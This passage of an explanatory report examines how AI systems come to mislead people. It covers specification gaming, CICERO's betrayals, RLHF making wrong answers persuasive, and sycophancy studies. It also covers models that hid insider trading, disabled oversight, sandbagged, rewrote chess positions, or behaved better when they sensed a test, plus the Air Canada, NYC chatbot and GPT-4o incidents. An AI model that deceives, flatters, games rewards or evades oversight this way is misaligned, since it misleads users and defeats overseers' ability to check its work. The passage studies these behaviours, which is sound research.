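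The largest dispute is over how many people can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally approved a nationwide "collective" for the age claim. People aged 40 and over can join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. The plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations at that stage, and the approval mainly allowed notices to be sent to other applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to run the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability.

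Workday opposed the class action on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two different companies built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data, that each employer configures them separately, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

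### What a rejected applicant can prove

To win a disparate impact claim, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it, and prove that the practice caused it. A rejected applicant has little evidence for this, because the software's score goes to the employer and the applicant gets only a refusal or no reply.

A hundred rejections are weak evidence of discrimination on their own. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through its system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. For people applying for competitive jobs with a 3 percent chance each time, it would happen to about one in 21. Mobley's record could reflect discrimination or bad luck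 in a hard market, and only a comparison with other applicants could distinguish between them.

That comparison requires the employers' data. In 2025 Lin expected that Workday could probably retrieve enough of it to notify applicants, and that graduation years could often stand in for age. But Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court has since refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and sits in separate accounts that Workday is not free to access. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. The expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

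Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison cannot show whether the software raised the rate of rejection, because it comes from the declarations of people who joined the lawsuit after employers had turned them down. The same pattern among all applicants would be strong evidence for the company. Measuring the software's effect would require comparing the scores and outcomes of older and younger applicants at the employers that used the feature, and those employers are not defendants in the case.

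## How do AI systems learn to mislead people when nobody built them to?

In the hiring experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations left out the role of race and sex in some decisions, although nobody had asked for misleading reasons. Developers train language models largely on judgments of their output, and whoever judges it can only reward what they see.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls the general problem specification gaming, in which a system maximises its objective in an unexpected way that satisfies the instructions but not the intention behind them. If the objective is somebody's approval, giving that person a false impression can work as well as doing what they wanted.

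Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant to repair faulty programs. Raters spend a few minutes on each result and give 10 points for a repair that appears to work and 2 points for an honest message that the assistant could not fix the fault. When a repair fails, the assistant can send that message or hand over a program that only looks repaired. If the raters catch 30 percent of the false repairs and give them zero, a false repair scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the honest messages gradually disappear.

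With these numbers, honesty earns a higher average reward only if the raters catch more than 80 percent of the false repairs. If the developer also deducts 10 points for each one they catch, the average reward for a false repair falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. That is still twice the reward for honesty, but the raters now need to catch just over 40 percent to make honesty the better strategy. An assistant that is better at real repairs also has fewer failures to hide.

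### A robot hand and a Diplomacy player

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind met this problem in 2017 while training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They used the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the one that comes closer to the goal. The software learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators approved because they had trouble judging depth from the video. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to see. There is often no such simple remedy when people have to judge a legal opinion or a long computer program.

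Meta's program CICERO misled its opponents in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. Meta had trained part of CICERO on human games in which the players seemed truthful, and said in 2022 that the program was largely honest with the other players. In 40 online games, CICERO ranked in the top 10 percent of people who had played more than one game.

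Park and colleagues examined records of these games and found that CICERO repeatedly deceived other players. In one game, it played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to support England if anybody entered the North Sea. Once England trusted the promise, CICERO told Germany that they could attack.

CICERO chose its moves with a planning program and wrote messages to fit the moves it was planning at the time. A promise could therefore be accurate when CICERO made it but no longer hold a turn later, after the planner had found a better move. Park and colleagues object that an honest commitment also has to be kept. The design also does not explain the North Sea promise, because CICERO made its agreement with Germany before it made that promise.

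CICERO is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because Diplomacy rewards betrayal and its players expect it. But it does show that a developer's wish for honesty may have little effect. Meta wanted an honest player and took steps to get one, yet CICERO still betrayed its allies.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Developers now train language models with a version of the robot researchers' method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores. An answer's correctness affects its score only as far as the raters noticed it and the reward model learned from their choices to detect it.

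*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one made for this task and one based on general human preferences. In the other task, a small model wrote programs and earned its reward when they passed the two simplest of each problem's many tests.

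The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. The evaluators judged work the models produced before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
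|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The readers used their full three minutes either way, and the students spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after the training, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

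Wen and colleagues also examined how the wrong answers persuaded people. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on running their own tests. One faulty program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The version written before RLHF passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests, yet its faults were much easier to catch.

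Much of this result may come from faults in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading task with the general reward model. They found that the training software had cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages for them and judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could only judge how an argument sounded. In their first reruns, the language model learned to choose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

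When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the software had also cut about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them they had deliberately limited the information because human raters can't read everything either. But Wen and colleagues' paper did not mention these limits and presented the setup as standard practice.

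The failed replication fits the example of the invented coding assistant. A model that can't see the passage has almost no chance of answering correctly, and a grader who can't see it either can't check the answer, so the model can earn reward only by being persuasive. Once the model had the passage, answering correctly became a better way to earn reward. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that RLHF makes models misleading in general, but more plausible evidence that it does so on tasks the model can't do and the grader can't check. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products.

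*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a model that did have the relevant facts. The model advised customers in a simulated shop and could see product information that they could not. The researchers trained it on customers' immediate satisfaction. When its information showed that the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer had asked for, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8 percent of cases before training and 67.9 percent after. When the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

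When the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products, the probabilities it assigned to the answers had not deteriorated in the same way. They conclude that it had become "uncommitted" to reporting the facts more than confused about them. Those probabilities are only a rough measure of what a model represents internally. The model was also small (Llama-3-8b), and its reward came from customers who had not yet discovered what they had bought. A reward based on their satisfaction a month later would have favoured different answers.

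Liang and colleagues also found more paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements. An assistant might recommend an investment fund for its strong past returns and leave out its high risks. A rater who checked each sentence would find no errors, and might approve the answer more confidently than before checking.

### Why models agree with users

Raters can also reward agreement, which leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how raters' small preference for agreement can become a large one in the model.

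In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. If all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and all correcting answers earn another, the odds that the model agrees with a false belief change by a simple factor:

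new odds = old odds × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting))

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time before training, and agreement earns half a point more than correction. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model now agrees 54 percent of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 76 percent of the time, though only the pressure has changed and the raters' preference is the same. A model that starts out agreeing only 1 percent of the time reaches about 3 percent at β = 2. If the raters had preferred correction by half a point, β = 2 would have cut the first model's agreement from 30 percent to 14 percent.

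Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the second problem is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they give feedback.

Researchers tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers became more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made the answers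 more truthful. RLHF can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions and still increase it on a large minority.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But the developer needs software that reliably recognises such answers, including those that endorse the belief only by implication, and the model may learn to exploit whatever the software misses.

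Recent models still give in under pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a confidently wrong user who never backed down and had to make a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that contain a factual mistake and 100 that contain a stereotype, and counted a model as giving in only if it stated the false claim as true without conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave in.

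| Model | Factual mistake, by turn 5 | Factual mistake, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 20 |

The factual columns include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model did not answer correctly at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which might have helped or hurt its own score, though a human checker agreed with 88 percent of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the turn 5 figures are probably closer to ordinary use. Even these figures are high, given that the models answered nearly all the questions correctly at first.

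Shorter tests of older models found less. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them their answer was wrong, regardless of what they had said. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13 to 27.5 percent of trials. On average, 19.4 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1 percent from wrong to right. Those changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but the reported drop is 6.3, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

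Developers measure sycophancy themselves, with more reassuring results. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's automated audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77. The audit measured unprompted praise, agreement and contrition, so a model could do well on it and still give in to a user who keeps arguing.

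Sycophantic answers don't necessarily leave people with false beliefs, so they don't necessarily meet the definition of deception by effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions about things like investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversation brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers to factual problems slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that people would move further apart.

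Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, but still learn something from the facts and counterarguments in the conversation. People who used a chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic converged less, but did not move further apart. They also found it less useful, which is some evidence that market pressure will not keep making chatbots more sycophantic. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. The conversations were mostly brief and about decisions in which the user had little emotional investment. Less experienced users may also fail to discount flattery, since people who rarely used AI converged less than regular users.

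### Why tests reward guessing

A model can also learn to state falsehoods from how tests are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most popular tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while admitting ignorance scores 0. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, even when the model has to pick a stranger's birthday from 365 days.

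Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each can answer 600 correctly without guessing, and has a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that responds "I don't know" to the other 400 scores 600. The model that guesses scores about 700 and makes about 300 false statements. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will release the one that guesses.

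Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and each 25 percent guess is worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points on average. The guessing model now scores 600 − 800 = −200 and the honest one still scores 600.

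OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models along with the paper. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 percent. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 percent. Judged by accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

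Penalties cannot remove every fabricated answer, because a model may be confident and wrong. Human raters can also undo the penalties' effect. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that express uncertainty, and often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. If so, training teaches a model to guess and to make the guess sound like knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' definition of deception does not cover a wrong guess on an automatically graded exam, because the grading program compares answers with a key and has no beliefs to distort. It is less clear whether the definition covers a made-up answer that a human rater marks higher because it sounded certain.

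### Concealment that nobody asked for

Summerfield and colleagues describe an early experiment that tested whether a model would hide what it did. The model managed a fictional share portfolio under pressure from a manager who wanted better results. After a colleague passed on an illegal tip, the model sometimes traded on it and gave the manager a different reason for the trade. Its reasoning trace, the working that some models write before they answer, included the statement that it "can't admit to acting on insider information".

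Later tests by Meinke and colleagues, cited in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, found deceptive behaviour in five leading models of 2024 across six scenarios. Some of the models introduced subtle errors into their work or disabled an oversight mechanism. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, across a large set of tests. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13 percent of cases and o4-mini in 8.7 percent. The rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 percent after training against this behaviour. Part of the drop may not carry over to real use, because the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did.

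The SPINE conversations offer evidence from newer models. In the cases that Tang and colleagues analysed, the reasoning trace still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the turns in which the model gave in. One simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its trace described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply did not contain one. Nobody had told the model to hide anything, although the simulated user had pressed it throughout the conversation.

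Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the research on concealment shows less than it appears to. In some of the tests that Meinke and colleagues ran, the instructions told the model to achieve its goal and added that "Nothing else matters". A model that then works around its developers may just be following the most forceful instruction it was given. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert may waver after learning that another is better, and people wouldn't interpret that as a threat to humanity.

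Summerfield and colleagues also object to what researchers count as misbehavior. They accept that o3 cheated in a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program, where it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves may just be bad ones. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, so those answers mainly showed that it could follow instructions.

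Reasoning traces need similar caution because they are not full records of how a model reached its answer. Experiments have found that models can rely on a hint without mentioning it in the trace. The correct position in DeepSeek's trace shows that the model had the information available when it gave in. It does not establish Tang and colleagues' interpretation that the model chose to please the user.

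The researchers who ran the share-trading experiment claimed less than their critics suggest. They called it an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* makes the stronger claim that nobody had designed, trained or instructed the models in Meinke and colleagues' tests to deceive. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the researchers asked for lies, but it doesn't answer the objection about pressure, because an instruction to pursue one goal above everything else makes lying more likely even if it doesn't mention lying.

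Evidence from ordinary use is a better answer to the objection that the prompts are contrived. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that 4.8 percent of o3's responses were deceptive in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, compared with 2.1 percent for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. In another test, which involved no threatening story, the company removed the images from a set of questions about images. o3 still answered confidently 86.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations behind the first pair.

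The training experiments also avoid some of the criticism, because they compare the same model before and after a change in its reward. Liang and colleagues' shop assistant made far more false claims after training than before, and this result does not depend on a striking anecdote or on what the model "wanted". However, results from a small model in a simulated shop may not apply to a commercial model.

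*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives a further reason to distrust tests built on short descriptions. Such a test might tell a model in three paragraphs that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act on its own, would have to pick out the same fact from a mass of emails, files and unrelated chat, and would have far more options than yes or no. It could behave better or worse than the answer suggests, so the argument weakens reassuring results as much as alarming ones. For example, a model that answers in a questionnaire that it would report its mistakes may not report them when it works as an agent. To find out, a developer would have to compare the agent's reports with the logs of what it did across a large sample of ordinary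 tasks.

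## What happened when chatbots misled the public?

Outsiders rarely see a chatbot's false answers because most of what it tells people stays in the conversation, but one Air Canada passenger kept a screenshot of a false answer.

### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the reply. The chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which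 excluded applications after the trip.

Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,640.36 and applied for the discount on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, a representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The representative also pointed out the link to the correct page, and Moffatt still got no refund.

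Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument about the link, because customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

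Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Nobody had to show that Air Canada meant to deceive anyone. It was enough that the company had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. (Two ten-dollar slips in his arithmetic, one in the price of the tickets and one in the reduced fare, make the damages C$20 too low.)

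Business Law Today notes that the tribunal's decision is not a court decision, and the law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. If an employee had written the reply in advance, everyone who asked would have received the same wrong answer, while a language model might have given it to only some of them. Neither possibility suggests that the software gave the answer because it pleased customers or sold tickets. On this evidence, the case looks like an ordinary error that the company was careless not to find.

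An employee could easily have found the error before launch by asking the chatbot about each of the airline's fare rules and comparing its replies with the policy pages. The chatbot's wrong answer linked to the page with the correct rule.

### New York City's chatbot for business owners

In March 2024, the month after the Air Canada decision, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the case at a panel discussion. "That can't happen to government," he said, in a recording obtained by the local newsroom The City (2024). The city had opened its own chatbot in October 2023 as part of its MyCity digital project. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city had said it would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages.

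Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, had meanwhile been asking the chatbot questions. They published its answers on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC obtained the replies about lockouts and rent in her own test, which she ran after the reporters contacted her.

| Subject | What the chatbot answered | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
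| Tenants with housing vouchers | Landlords may refuse them | Illegal, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Cash | A restaurant may refuse it | Businesses must accept it under a 2020 city law |
| Workers' tips | An employer may take them | Illegal, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Locking out a tenant | Legal | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
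| Rent | No limits | Limits apply to many rent-stabilized homes |
| Funeral prices | A business may conceal them | Illegal under federal rules |

The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked it the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A chatbot that was right half the time would give ten wrong answers in a row only about once in a thousand tries. So it regularly misled people on this point, though nobody knows how many business owners acted on its answers.

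In most of the published errors, the chatbot told a business that it could do something the law forbids. This pattern is poor evidence that the chatbot had learned to please its users. They might well have liked these answers, but software that fails to find the relevant rule will also report that no rule exists.

The city's technology office replied that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems and kept the chatbot online in the meantime. The city also expanded its warnings, telling visitors to double-check everything and not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When The City and The Markup asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. Rivers had refused to let Air Canada leave the checking to its customers, although his decision has no force in New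 York.

Officials later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" while looking for savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) puts the reported cost of building its foundations at nearly $600,000. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the reporters published their test, and its page described this as the end of a "beta test".

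At launch, perhaps nobody had looked for this harm. From April 2024, the people in charge knew about it and tolerated it, hoping the software would improve. One of the mayor's advisers compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest in its early days. But a wrong turn delays a driver by a few minutes, while a landlord who locks out a tenant breaks the law and leaves someone without a home.

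City lawyers could have listed the 50 rules that small businesses most often break, written a question and correct answer for each, and asked the chatbot each question many times, because its replies vary. If one reply in ten is wrong, ten attempts will reveal the error about 65 percent of the time and thirty attempts about 96 percent. This test was feasible, since the reporters did a rougher version through the public web page and the city employs the people who enforce these rules.

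In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose their automated customer service systems, offer customers a person to talk to, and avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Two months earlier, a state audit had found that the city itself had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI, according to McDonough (2026) in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*.

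### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, ChatGPT had a fault in how it treated its users' opinions, which a list of questions with known answers would not have caught. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a person who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

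By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison called the statement "relatively thin". On 2 May the company published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

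OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

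An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 0.6 points on the main signal, but the flattering one wins by 1 point on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the ratings have 20 percent, the frank answer is ahead by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 points. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.04 points, so training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

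Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of chat performance, mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly dealt with harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not report sycophancy as such. Managers gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

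The A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the training. If people reward flattery, the better a model has learned to flatter them, the better it will do in such a test.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and the company's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. On the scale of intent, the case falls between harm that nobody looked for and a warning that the people in charge ignored, because the testers did raise a doubt, but only a vague one.

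OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since researchers had been publishing measurements of it since at least 2023. It could have asked the old and new versions the same questions twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user, and counted how often each version changed its answer to agree. It could also have asked testers to rate flattery directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a more sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95 percent of the time. However, the researchers had made those chatbots to differ, and a gradual drift from one update to the next would be harder to notice. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let such problems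 block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### What flattery does to people

Nobody has published a measurement of how the April update affected users. The largest experiments on flattering advice used other versions, which researchers had instructed either to flatter or not to flatter.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The community had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

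The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn chat. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models did, and half talked to a model that did not endorse them. Afterwards, people in the first group rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among the 1,605 people who only imagined being in a dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

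They also rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, which would explain why an A/B test might favour a faulty model. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not measurably reduce its effect on their judgment. Disclosure rules like New York's may therefore do little to reduce the influence of flattery.

This design compared approval with disapproval but had no neutral adviser, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn. The live chats also had no independent judgment of who had been right, so people who were more convinced they were right were not necessarily mistaken.

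In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare a flattering model with a neutral one, and they found smaller effects. The main study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those in the AI groups discussed personal problems with a model four times a week. Afterwards, people who used the flattering model were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. They were also 0.37 points more inclined to turn to the AI for advice, relative to friends and family. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants had a single conversation about a conflict. Compared with the neutral model, the flattering one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that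 person's perspective less.

Evidence on confidence is also mixed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they talked to a chatbot, and the rise did not differ significantly between flattering and objective versions. But confidence fell in 13.9 percent of conversations with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent of those with an ordinary one. The main harm of flattery may be that it leaves fewer people with useful doubts, although the overall test of these differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

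Whether users want flattery seems to depend on the subject. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model on a personal problem, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who were making decisions about things like investments, enjoyed the extra-flattering chatbot less than the ordinary one. A developer that tests a new model mainly on practical questions could therefore conclude that users dislike excessive flattery, and miss that many like it when they ask about personal problems.

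## Can a test show that an algorithm is fair?

A test for flattery can count how often a chatbot replaces a correct answer with one the user prefers. Before a test for discrimination, someone has to decide what to count, because a system can be wrong about people in several ways, and a group that does badly on one measure may do well on another. Amsterdam ran into this problem when it tried to build a fairer welfare model than those that had caused scandals elsewhere in the Netherlands.

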